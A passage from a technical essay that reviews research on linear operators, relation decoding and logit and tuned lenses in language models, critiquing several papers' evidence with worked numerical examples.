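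The comparison across languages has the same weakness. An untouched sentence scores the same whichever language the prototype came from, so steady scores could mean that the prototype transfers well or that it does very little. Freenor and Alvarez also report similarities above 0.95 between the averages for negation in different languages. They describe these as averages of the changed sentences' vectors after rotation. Rotation has moved every plain sentence to e₁, so the changed versions all lie near e₁ too. With the invented numbers above, two languages whose negation steps had nothing in common would still reach 0.90.

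They compared RISE with random prototypes of the same length. For English negation in text-embedding-3-large, RISE scored 0.210 and random prototypes scored 0.041 on "normalized improvement", a measure they don't define. It can't simply be the gain over the untouched sentence, because a random step in a space with this many dimensions nearly always moves a sentence slightly further from its target, which would make the random score negative. The comparison suggests that RISE finds a direction related to negation, but it doesn't show how much of the change that direction accounts for.

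RISE's best result comes from a different kind of test. Freenor and Alvarez trained a classifier to detect negation, using sentences moved by either RISE or the mean difference vector, and tested it on 1,919 new English sentences. It was right 93.0% of the time with RISE and 87.2% with the mean difference vector. This gap is surprising given how close the two methods are elsewhere, and it comes from a single task. The classifier is also a probe, so its accuracy doesn't show whether each moved sentence ends up next to its own negation. Freenor and Alvarez don't report how accurate the same classifier is when trained on real negated sentences.

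### Does the order of changes matter?

If every change of meaning is a fixed step, the order of changes can't matter, because h + a + b equals h + b + a for any representation h and steps a and b. On a sphere, the two orders can give different results, but Freenor and Alvarez prove that for small steps the difference is at most proportional to the product of the steps' lengths. They regard this as strong evidence that meaning changes behave like adding vectors.

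However, the proof depends only on RISE and the geometry of spheres. It applies to any two small prototypes, including random ones, and would hold even if an embedding model had learned nothing about negation. To learn something about the model, we would need a composition test on sentences changed twice, which Freenor and Alvarez don't report.

There is good reason to expect trouble with treating changes of meaning as fixed steps, because the order of the changes can matter. If we negate "The shop opens" and then make it conditional on rain, we get "If it rains, the shop doesn't open". If we make it conditional first and then negate it, we get "It's not the case that if it rains, the shop opens". The first result rules out the shop opening in the rain, while the second only denies that rain guarantees it. Linguists call this a difference in scope, which is how much of the sentence the "not"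 applies to.

An operator that ignores order predicts the same vector for both sentences. If the embedding model gives them clearly different vectors, at least one prediction must be wrong. If it gives them nearly the same vector, the operator may describe the model well, but the model has lost most of the distinction between the sentences. Fitting separate steps for negating the main clause and negating the whole conditional could avoid this problem, but each new kind of scope would need its own step.

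RISE's negation step also fails on double negation, as operation A does in the two-number example. Matrices can avoid both problems, because applying some matrices twice restores the original vector, and applying two matrices in a different order usually gives a different result.

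## Can one matrix carry a subject to its object, and does it do more than a probe?

The practice of giving each relation its own matrix began with a small arithmetic problem in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000). Paccanaro and Hinton represented concepts as vectors and relations as matrices. To apply a relation to a concept, they multiplied the concept's vector by the relation's matrix and looked for the concept whose vector was closest to the result. Baroni and Zamparelli's adjective matrices work in much the same way, but they act on ready-made word vectors, whereas Paccanaro and Hinton learned the vectors and matrices together.

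### Numbers on a circle

The concepts were the numbers 0 to 9. The relations were +0 and adding or subtracting 1, 2, 3 or 4, starting again at 0 after 9, so 9 + 3 is 2. We can solve this by hand in two dimensions by placing the numbers 36° apart on a circle and making each relation a rotation. For example, 4 is at 144°, and +3 rotates it by 108° to 252°, where 7 lies. Adding a fixed vector for each relation wouldn't work, because adding 1 ten times has to lead back to the starting number, and adding the same vector ten times does so only if the vector is zero.

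Paccanaro and Hinton trained on 70 of the 90 possible facts, and the learned vectors and matrices gave the right answer for all 90. The numbers ended up on a circle, but not in numerical order, with +1 as a rotation of −108.02° and +2 as a rotation of 144.02°. Rotating by −108.02° twice gives −216.04°, which is the same as 143.96°. Apart from a change in length, applying the +1 matrix twice is therefore nearly the same as applying the +2 matrix once.

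Training could not simply minimise the distance between the prediction Ra and the correct vector b, because shrinking every vector to zero would achieve that. Instead, it raised the score of the correct answer relative to all concepts v:

exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

A second task used two family trees, with 24 people, 12 relations such as "aunt", and 112 facts. Hinton's 1986 neural network did poorly when more than four of these facts were missing from its training data. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) reported that its method generalised better on family relations than any earlier published method.

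These matrices work partly because the vectors were trained to fit them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require one matrix per relation. If such matrices describe a language model anyway, we have learned something about the model.

### Getting the matrix from a language model

Hernandez and colleagues looked for them in prompts like "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject's vector in a middle layer and o the last-layer vector that decodes to "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the layers in between compute some function o = F(s). F is nonlinear, but its slope at any one subject is a matrix, called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes as the j-th number of s changes. Near an example subject sᵢ with Jacobian Jᵢ,

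F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) = Jᵢs + (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Each example therefore gives a matrix and an offset. Averaging both over the examples gives the operator:

W = average of Jᵢ, b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Suppose s is a single number, F(s) = s², and the examples are 1 and 3. The slopes are 2 and 6, and the offsets are 1 − 2 = −1 and 9 − 18 = −9. Averaging each pair gives the operator 4s − 5. At s = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4, and at s = 10 it gives 35 instead of 100. The method works only if F is close to a straight line over the region where the subjects lie.

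The method needs few examples because each one provides a full matrix of slopes, about 16.8 million numbers in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The same example would give an ordinary regression only one pair of vectors.

The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow. For the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues list, moving from one subject to another changed o by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They suspect layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network, so that changes in size don't carry through. Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

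o ≈ βWs + b

They chose one β for each language model. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. With β at 0, only b remains, so the operator returns the same answer for every subject, which still matches the model's prediction 17% of the time.

### Turning a trumpeter into a guitarist

An operator can also run backwards. If two subjects s and s′ have the objects o and o′, subtracting one equation from the other removes b. Leaving β aside, we get o′ − o = W(s′ − s), so the change needed in the subject is

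Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Suppose W has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), and b = (1, 0). For s = (1, 3), Ws is (3, 2), and adding b gives (4, 2). Suppose "trumpet" is at (4, 2) and "guitar" is at (4, 6). To change the output from "trumpet" to "guitar", we have to add (0, 4) to it. W doubles the first number of s and puts the result in the second position, so we add (2, 0) to s. The edited subject is (3, 3), and the operator takes it to (3, 6) + (1, 0) = (4, 6).

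To test the edit, Hernandez and colleagues took o′ from another subject, such as Cat Stevens, for whom GPT-J predicts "guitar". They added Δs to the vector at "Miles Davis" and let the model's own layers finish the computation. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the most likely next token.

Inverting the whole matrix works badly because it amplifies noise. If W shrinks some direction to a thousandth of its length, the inverse stretches any noise along that direction a thousandfold. They therefore used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts W only along the directions it scales by the largest factors.

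### Which relations work?

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Most of the relations are factual, and the rest concern common sense, word forms and stereotypes, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues built an operator from eight examples. For each example, they put the other seven in the prompt to make the relation clear. They tested the operator only on facts that GPT-J itself got right, and repeated this with 24 different sets of examples.

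For 48% of the relations, they found a robust operator, one that gave the right object for most subjects. These are some of the results:

| Relation | Faithfulness (%) | Successful edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93 | 97 |
| Country to capital | 84 | 94 |
| Athlete to sport | 78 | 90 |
| Person to occupation | 41 | 55 |

No linear method got above 6% at any layer for companies and their CEOs, even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

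Three simpler operators were less faithful than the full one: adding a fixed vector to s, decoding s directly, and a linear regression on the same eight examples. Applying the method to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it, also worked badly, so the early layers must add something the operator depends on.

Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, about as often as replacing s with the other subject's vector s′. Across relations, faithfulness and edit success had a correlation of 0.84. This correlation is partly a result of tuning, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two measures agree and layers to make edits work. It was 0.58 with β at 1, and 0.74 with layers chosen for faithfulness instead.

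Edits worked more often than predictions for almost every relation. This makes sense because an edit doesn't depend on b, and the model's own layers compute the output after the edit. An edit can succeed if Δs points in roughly the right direction, even where βWs + b would decode to the wrong word.

Both tests check only the first token of the answer, which is a problem for some relations. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, in which the model's answer to where someone studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. An operator that always produces "University" would look fairly faithful without encoding where anyone studied.

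### The attribute lens

Once we have the operator for a relation, we can apply it to any vector in the network and decode the result. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. At each layer and token, the operator for sports lets us decode a sport from the vector, and the operator for universities lets us decode a university. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", both lenses gave high scores to the right attributes of Bradley, a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton, although the prompt mentions neither.

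They also tried the lens on prompts designed to mislead the model. One kind states a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then starts the sentence again. GPT-J almost always continues with "Oslo". Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct 2% of the time, while the lens's top result, when applied to the last mention of the subject, was correct 54% of the time. When the prompt instead told the model to repeat the false statement exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%.

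The vector at "England" can still point to London while the model writes "Oslo". A probe could show this too, but probes usually need labelled training data and pick from a fixed list of capitals. The lens gets its weights from the model's derivatives and can return any token in the vocabulary.

### Does W or b do the work?

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the multiplication by W and the addition of a vector separately, on word pairs from an older collection of analogies. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, Ws + b matched GPT-J's prediction 95% of the time, and Ws alone 90%. On other relations, such as animals and their young, leaving out b lowered the figure from 61% to 40%. Adding a fixed vector without multiplying by W failed on word forms but did well on many of the other relations.

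The number of different first tokens among the answers helps explain this. The 50 plurals begin with 47 different tokens, so no single vector can push every noun towards its plural. The answers to a question about nationality begin with only 13 different tokens, and b can make all of them more likely at once. Words with the prefix "un-" also fit this explanation, since they begin with only seven different tokens and prefix relations were among the few word-form relations where b made a large difference.

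W handled some irregular words, such as "child" and "children", but for nouns ending in "-ness", its top result was the full word in 7 cases and just the stem in 35. Xia and Kalita's results show that W predicts word forms well. They did not test edits, so the results don't show that changing s along W's directions would change the form.

Rohweder and colleagues separated the parts in another way, by swapping them between relations. They took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and built one operator for capitals and one for largest cities. They then combined the b of each with the W of the other, and did the same for two relations about athletes. The table gives the number of correct answers:

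| Relation (b) | Subjects | With its own W | With the other relation's W | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country to largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete to position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete to sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the b for capitals, the operator produces as many correct capitals using the W from the largest-city relation as it does using its own W. In these relations, W mostly encodes which country or athlete is the subject, and b determines which attribute is returned. For plurals, W has to encode both the subject and the relation.

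### Answers already in the subject's vector

If W mainly passes on information about the subject, the answer may already be in the subject's vector before the model processes the question. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show one way this could work in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proving that a one-layer transformer can store a random answer for each of N subjects and R relations if each subject's vector is a sum of R parts, one per relation. The MLP then keeps the part for the relation being queried. The required dimension of the vectors is proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a few dimensions per relation.

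Training produced much the same solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the network learned every fact using vectors of 128 numbers, but needed 512 when the subjects' vectors were frozen at random values. For each relation, one linear map could recover the answer from the learned vectors almost perfectly, including for subjects not used to fit it. Ravfogel and colleagues then made the smallest change to a vector that, according to these maps, would swap the answer for one relation. The network usually gave the new answer and kept its answers for other relations.

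In a further test, they froze the trained network, invented new facts and computed subject vectors to hold them. The network got many of the new facts right without retraining, so its MLP could not have been just a list of the old facts. When the vectors were too small, between 78% and 84% of the errors were answers about the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

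This would explain why one matrix per relation can be enough. The network as a whole is nonlinear because it has to respond to the relation. Once the relation is fixed, the network only has to keep one part of a sum and drop the others, which is a linear operation.

In real language models, the evidence comes only from probes, because Ravfogel and colleagues didn't repeat the edits or the freezing test there. They trained an affine map for each relation, from the subject's vector to the output vector of the answer's first token. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, the map at the best layer gave the right token 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

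Rohweder and colleagues found further support by testing whether they could predict an operator's faithfulness without using its relation. They averaged Jacobians for the prompt "… is known for" over entities of one type, such as countries, and applied the result to each entity's vector. They then checked how highly the decoded output ranked the model's answer to a question about that entity, such as what its capital is. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this rank correlated with the operator's faithfulness at 0.74. For example, capitals rank high and their operator is 87.5% faithful, while the operator for people's fathers is 7.5% faithful.

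The prediction was weaker in other models, with a correlation of only 0.43 in GPT-J. In GPT-J and one of the Qwen models, decoding the subject's vector predicted faithfulness better than the averaged Jacobians did. The prediction also fails for some relations in OLMo-3-7B. For example, first names have a faithful operator for gender, though no name is "known for" its gender. Gender has so few possible answers that an operator can succeed without the answer being prominent in the vector.

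### Using one relation's operator on another

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested how specific these operators are. They applied each relation's operator to the subjects of every other relation and recorded how often it gave the correct object. The results form a square table, and all the high scores would be on the diagonal if each operator captured only its own relation.

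In GPT-J, many scores off the diagonal were well above zero, and some exceeded 70%. To see the pattern more clearly, Christ and colleagues extended the dataset to 79 relations, many with something in common. The operators for the gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were interchangeable, scoring around 65%. The occupation operator did better on personality traits than the operator built for them. Relations with countries as answers formed another group, and antonyms of adjectives and nouns formed a third. Scores between groups with nothing in common were zero. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar groups.

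Christ and colleagues conclude that these operators extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and don't represent particular relations. An operator for "city in country" would then read off the country associated with a vector, whether the subject is a city, a landmark or a dish.

The evidence from gender is weaker than the evidence from countries. With two possible answers, always giving the more common one is right at least half the time, so 65% accuracy shows little. An operator that often picks the right country out of dozens must get information from the subject. Some overlaps also have nothing to do with meaning. The operator for the first letter of a word works on superlatives, probably because "bright" and "brightest" begin with the same token. Relations also don't always group as expected. Gender split into one group for roles and another for names, while relations about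 age had nothing in common.

### Forty-seven matrices in under a million numbers

If operators overlap this much, storing each one separately is wasteful. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single model in which every matrix has the form

W = P C Qᵀ

Qᵀ compresses the subject's vector to between 10 and 300 numbers, C mixes these numbers, and P expands the result to full size. All relations share P and Q, but each has its own C, which is a weighted sum of a few fixed matrices. If C maps 50 numbers to 50 numbers and is built from eight fixed matrices, the method has about 460,000 parameters, including those that compress the description of each relation into eight weights.

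Versions of the compressed model with fewer than a million numbers gave more correct answers than the original operators, which averaged 41%. This comparison favours the compressed model, because it was trained on the correct answers, while each Jacobian operator came from only eight examples. In a fairer test, on subjects that were not in the training data, the compressed model averaged 42% across the 79 relations, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. The compressed model therefore keeps some ability to handle new subjects, but its success is much more modest than the reduction from 788 million numbers suggests.

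Christ and colleagues also held out entire relations from training. The model receives a vector that describes the new relation and has to produce an operator for it. With everyday relations, this worked only when the training set contained a relation so similar that that relation's operator would have worked just as well. But when they trained on about three quarters of 50 arithmetic relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", the model got 96% of answers right on the rest.

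They leave the difference unexplained, but the circle of numbers suggests a reason. Every rotation by an angle θ is a weighted sum of the same two matrices:

cos θ × [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + sin θ × [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

A new rotation therefore needs only two new weights, which change smoothly with the number we add. Something similar can hold even if GPT-J's numbers don't lie on a circle. But the relation between a company and its CEO isn't halfway between two other relations.

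Arithmetic also shows that not every operator extracts a single property. "Plus 6" has to map 13 to 19, and "minus 3" has to map it to 10. Both operators can use the same information from the vector for 13, but they have to transform it differently.

### Reading and writing

A bit of algebra makes the connection with probes exact. We can write any matrix as a sum of pairs of directions:

Ws = Σ σₖ (vₖ · s) uₖ

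Here vₖ and uₖ are vectors of length 1, and σₖ is a positive number. The dot product vₖ · s measures how far s extends along vₖ, as a linear probe does. The result determines how much of uₖ goes into the output. The rank of the matrix is the number of pairs of vₖ and uₖ.

The matrix from the trumpet example has two pairs. One reads the first number of s, doubles it and writes it along (0, 1). The other reads the second number and writes it along (1, 0). For s = (1, 3), this gives 2 × 1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 2), as before. The edit added (2, 0) because only the first pair writes in the direction that had to change.

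Suppose an operator for the gender of occupations has one important pair, which reads a gender direction and writes the difference between "woman" and "man". If the gender associations of personality traits lie along the same direction, the operator will work on them too, and cross-evaluation will detect this. In the compressed model, Q contains the reading directions that all relations share, P contains the shared writing directions, and C connects the two.

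The decoding step removes the remaining difference from a probe. If we include β in W and leave aside the final normalisation, the score of a word y with output vector γ(y) is

γ(y) · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀγ(y)) · s + γ(y) · b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on s, with weights Wᵀγ(y) and a constant. A linear probe can therefore match any faithfulness score that an operator achieves. A low score doesn't show that the answer is missing from s, or even that no linear probe could find it, since the operator's weights may be poor estimates.

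In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe directly on a model's answers. They ask the model a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in, and record the probabilities it gives to "past", "present" and "future". The probe predicts these probabilities from the vector of the sentence without the question. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities agree. For tense, it was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

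The labels here are the model's own answers, right or wrong. Llama 3.1 was bad at recognising subjective sentences, yet a probe on its middle layers could roughly predict its wrong answers. The method also found linear relations that Jacobian operators had missed, so some failures in earlier studies may come from how researchers estimated W.

The effect of a question's wording is less clear. Valer and colleagues found that rephrasing a question could change how well the probe worked. In earlier work, Hernandez and colleagues tried four ways of asking for a country's capital, and faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%.

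### From an operator to a better probe

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted operators to get directions for concepts such as "located in France". They took the vectors o that the model produces for "France", computed W†(o − b), where W† is the low-rank pseudoinverse of W, averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. To classify a city, they chose the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's vector. To edit the city's vector, they subtracted the old country's direction and added the new country's direction at every layer.

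They compared this with a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, and with simply averaging the vectors of French cities:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, accuracy (%) | Llama 2 7B, edits (%) | GPT-J, accuracy (%) | GPT-J, edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted operator | 81 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Support vector machine | 73 | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Average of subjects | 70 | 55 | 73 | 56 |

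These figures give every relation equal weight. If every test example counts equally instead, the operator's lead in accuracy shrinks to between 2 and 4 points in Llama 2 and is no longer consistent in GPT-J, while the operator's lead in edit success grows to at least 9 points in both models. An edit succeeds here if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, which is easier than making the new answer the top prediction.

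The advantage in edits fits the earlier distinction between a probe's weights and a step. The weights in the equation above come from Wᵀ, which emphasises the directions that W transmits most strongly. W† divides by those strengths to find the change in s that produces a given change in the output. So the vectors Chanin and colleagues use to classify subjects are steps. Their experiments show that these vectors also classify well, which doesn't follow from the algebra.

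The best results came from keeping only about 200 of Llama 2's 4,096 directions. Chanin and colleagues think discarding the rest is why the method generalises well. They were puzzled that, when they built an operator from a single example, a city in another country worked better for finding the direction for France (69% accuracy) than a French city did (31%).

The formula for b may explain it. With one example, b is oᵢ − Wsᵢ, so W†(o − b) is W†(o − oᵢ) + W†Wsᵢ. If the example is also French, o and oᵢ are nearly the same, so the first term is close to zero and the second is part of one French city's vector. If the example is Japanese, the first term is a step from Japan to France, which is much closer to what a classifier needs.

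### What the operator adds

An operator followed by the decoder is a linear probe, so it can't predict words that no probe could predict. One advantage of a Jacobian operator is that it can't memorise labels as a trained probe can, because its weights measure how the model's output responds to small changes in s. The compressed operators of Christ and colleagues lack this advantage because they learned from correct answers, so they need the same controls as any other trained probe.

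Another advantage is that the operator outputs a vector, which the model can decode by comparing it with every word in its vocabulary. An operator built from eight musicians can therefore produce "tuba" even if none of them plays it, whereas a classifier trained on the same eight could only choose among their instruments.

An operator also gives a specific prediction of how far and in what direction to move s to change the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues tried the same with a probe, but a probe's weights only show which changes would affect the probe's own score. The operator's edits worked better, and for many relations about as well as substituting another subject's vector. This is the best evidence that the operators describe something the model uses. It is available for the relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, but not for Xia and Kalita's word forms.

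Faithfulness and edits measure only which word comes out, so they don't test whether Ws + b is close to the whole vector o. They also don't test whether operators can be composed. Paccanaro and Hinton's matrices can be, because their inputs and outputs lie in the same space. A Jacobian operator, however, takes a subject's vector from a middle layer and returns a last-layer vector suited to predicting a word. To find the mother of someone's wife, we can't simply apply the operator for "mother" to the output of the operator for "wife", because that output is a last-layer vector and the "mother" operator takes a middle-layer one. An operator for an action, such as moving an apple between boxes, would likewise have to return a vector that the next action's operator could take as input.

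Ravfogel and colleagues' theory suggests that this is hard for the network too. Their only design that follows a chain of k relations in one pass with a small MLP needs subject vectors that already hold the answer to every possible chain, so the size of the vectors grows with Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations. With 10 relations and three steps, that is 1,000 chains. The alternative is an MLP large enough to look up each fact separately. If the model can output the wife's name first, it can look up her vector and start again, and vectors of size proportional to R log N + k are enough.

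## How does a representation change from layer to layer?

To identify someone's wife's mother in a single forward pass, a model has to find the wife in some layers and her mother in later ones. Researchers usually track such changes by training a probe on every layer, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT. The probes show what can be decoded from each layer, but how one layer's representation turns into the next is still open to interpretation.

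A linear probe for tense might score 70% at layer 5 and 90% at layer 6. Layer 6 may have added information about tense, or it may only have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers. The second explanation is more likely if a more powerful probe also reaches 90% at layer 5.

The probe's score can also stay the same when a layer changes every vector. If a layer rotates every vector by 90°, taking (x, y) to (−y, x), a property that was in the first number is now in the second. Researchers train a new probe at each layer, so the new probe learns to use the second number and scores as well as the previous layer's probe.

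### A direction that turns around

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction and layer, they computed a factuality direction, the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, but they diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in later layers. Probe scores alone would not have revealed this change, because linear probes separated true from false statements well under both instructions.

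They call this a rotation. It appeared with many wordings of the instruction to lie, and in a spatial task where the model had to say whether an object was on another person's left or right.

The layers may not be rotating anything, though. Suppose part of the vector records whether the statement is true, and another part records which answer the model is about to give. Let t and a be the average differences in these two parts, at right angles to each other. An honest model answers "true" to true statements, so its factuality direction is t + a. A lying model gives the opposite answers, so its direction is t − a. The cosine similarity between them is

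(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

This is 1 before the model has an answer, 0 when the two parts are equally large, and −0.8 when a is three times as long as t. Layers could therefore produce the whole effect just by adding the answer to the residual stream. One way to check is to add the two directions. The sum is 2t, which should stay the same from layer to layer if the layers only add an answer. If they rotate the lying direction until it opposes the honest one, the sum should shrink towards zero.

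Yang and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible by replacing the outputs of selected heads in honest runs with those heads' average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the answers, and the rotation grew along with it, while replacing random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the lying and the rotation probably have a common cause. Heads that write the answer into the residual stream would be such a cause.

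### Jumping to the last layer

To describe the change itself, we need a function from one layer's vectors to another's. The simplest function leaves each vector unchanged. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and decoded them into words as if they had come from the last layer. The post, *interpreting GPT*, calls this the logit lens. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the decoded continuation was "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones.

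The post also points out that a model could do the same computation but rotate its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then produce nonsense. It suggests that GPT-2 mostly avoids this because each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep information encoded in the same way across layers.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others in GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers, its average word probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. Their tuned lens applies an affine map Ah + b, with a different A and b for each layer, before decoding. They trained these maps as probes, using the model's own final probabilities as the labels, which greatly reduced the bias.

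They also checked whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens and erased each one from the model's vectors. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the directions rank in the same order for both.

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) used linear regression to fit a matrix that predicts a later layer's vector from an earlier layer's, for any two layers. In a 48-layer GPT-2, using a matrix to jump from an early layer straight to the last one gave the model's own top prediction 28–45% of the time. Up to layer 44, applying the matrix gave that prediction over 20 percentage points more often than leaving the vector unchanged.

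None of these maps shows which components change the representation. A matrix from layer 10 to layer 48 replaces 38 layers at once, and it can use anything in the early vector that correlates with the outcome. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a related objection, that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. To complete "The currency of the country where Kyoto is", a model may have to compute "Japan" before it can compute "yen". The tuned lens is trained only to match the final prediction, so it may show "yen" at a layer where the model has only computed "Japan".

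A newer method, the Jacobian lens, takes its matrix from the model's derivatives. Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight examples of one relation, whereas this lens averages them over many prompts and positions. The average includes effects on both current and later positions. Barez and colleagues write that the lens therefore describes how a vector influences the model's outputs, while the older lenses mainly estimate the next token. But a nonlinear network's derivatives vary with context, and a single average loses that variation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* addresses this by sorting each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobians within each one.

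### What carries over anyway

A good fit between neighbouring layers is less impressive than it looks. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found the matrix that best maps each layer to the next in several model families. They reported a linearity score of 0.99, where 1 means that the matrix predicts the next layer perfectly.

The score is 1 minus the squared error, after centring and rescaling the vectors. Suppose a layer adds to h a vector that is 10% as long as h and unrelated to it. A matrix that leaves h unchanged misses only this added vector, which is about 1% of the squared length, so it scores about 0.99 without predicting any of what the layer added. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted h and tried to predict only the addition, the scores fell considerably.

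Some components may still be close to linear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports this of individual MLPs in a model's middle layers. It then replaces 12 of them, one after another, with fixed linear maps, and fine-tunes the other layers after each replacement. This tests whether a model can work without those nonlinear steps, but it can't show that the original model wasn't using them, because the fine-tuned layers may compensate.

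### Splitting an update in two

Yoo splits a token's next-layer vector into a tokenwise part T(h) and a remainder r(h). To compute T(h), Yoo fits a separate matrix for each token, which is more flexible than using a single matrix per layer. Yoo finds the 64 vectors at the same layer that are most similar to the token's vector, fits a matrix that maps them to their own next-layer vectors, and applies that matrix to the token's vector.

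The matrix T has no access to the other words in the sentence, but it can still predict part of what attention brings in, because similar tokens often bring in similar information. So r doesn't contain everything that attention brings in. Yom Din and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where replacing attention with a linear map of each token's own vector did less damage than replacing the MLPs. Yoo doesn't equate r with attention either, and finds a similar split in Mamba models, which have no attention.

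Yoo then substitutes T(h) for the layer's real output and measures the change in the model's output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The main result is the rank correlation between this change and the fitting error, which is the length of r relative to the true next-layer vector:

| Model | Rank correlation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.91 |
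| Pythia-410M | 0.84 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.61 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.87 |

Yoo also finds that the full update (the next vector minus h) points in almost exactly the same direction as T(h) − h, while r is often more than 60° away from that direction. Yoo interprets this to mean that most of an update only rearranges what is in the vector, and that the computation that matters for the output is concentrated in r.

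### Is the remainder important, or just large?

The alignment between the full update and T(h) − h is weak evidence for this. Fitting T minimizes r, so T(h) − h will point the same way as the true update whenever the fit is good. Yoo does subtract h first, so the alignment can't come from the part that carries over. The large angles between r and the update aren't surprising, because in spaces with this many dimensions, an error unrelated to the update would usually be close to 90° from it.

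These models' vectors also have at least 512 dimensions, so a matrix can normally map 64 neighbours exactly to their targets. If the token isn't one of its own neighbours, its error then depends on how well those neighbours represent it. A rare word in an odd context may have poor neighbours, and therefore a large r, even if the layer does nothing special to it.

The length of the errors can also explain the correlations. For small errors in a given direction, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, whether or not the error has anything to do with the layer's computation. We would therefore expect a positive correlation even if r were noise.

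To hold the length fixed, a control could subtract from each token's true next-layer vector a remainder borrowed from another token and rescaled to the length of r. (Completely random directions would be a weaker control, since the model may ignore most of them.) If borrowed remainders produce the same correlation and changes of the same size, Yoo's result is only about length. If a token's own remainder does much more damage, its direction matters too. A second control could test whether the important computation is concentrated in r by removing an equally long piece of T(h) − h instead and comparing the damage. Yoo doesn't report either control.

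Some evidence comes from Yoo's comparison between linear maps and small neural networks (MLPs) fitted in the same role. The rows group the cases by the size of the fitting error, and the output changes are in thousandths:

| Error group | Error, linear | Error, MLP | Output change, linear | Output change, MLP | Correlation, linear | Correlation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
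| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 2.73 | 1.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 7.50 | 2.53 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.43 | 3.63 | 1.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

In the middle group, the MLP's error is slightly larger than the linear map's but changes the output less. In the high group, the MLP's error is only 8% smaller, but its effect on the output is two thirds smaller. Errors of similar size can therefore change the output by very different amounts.

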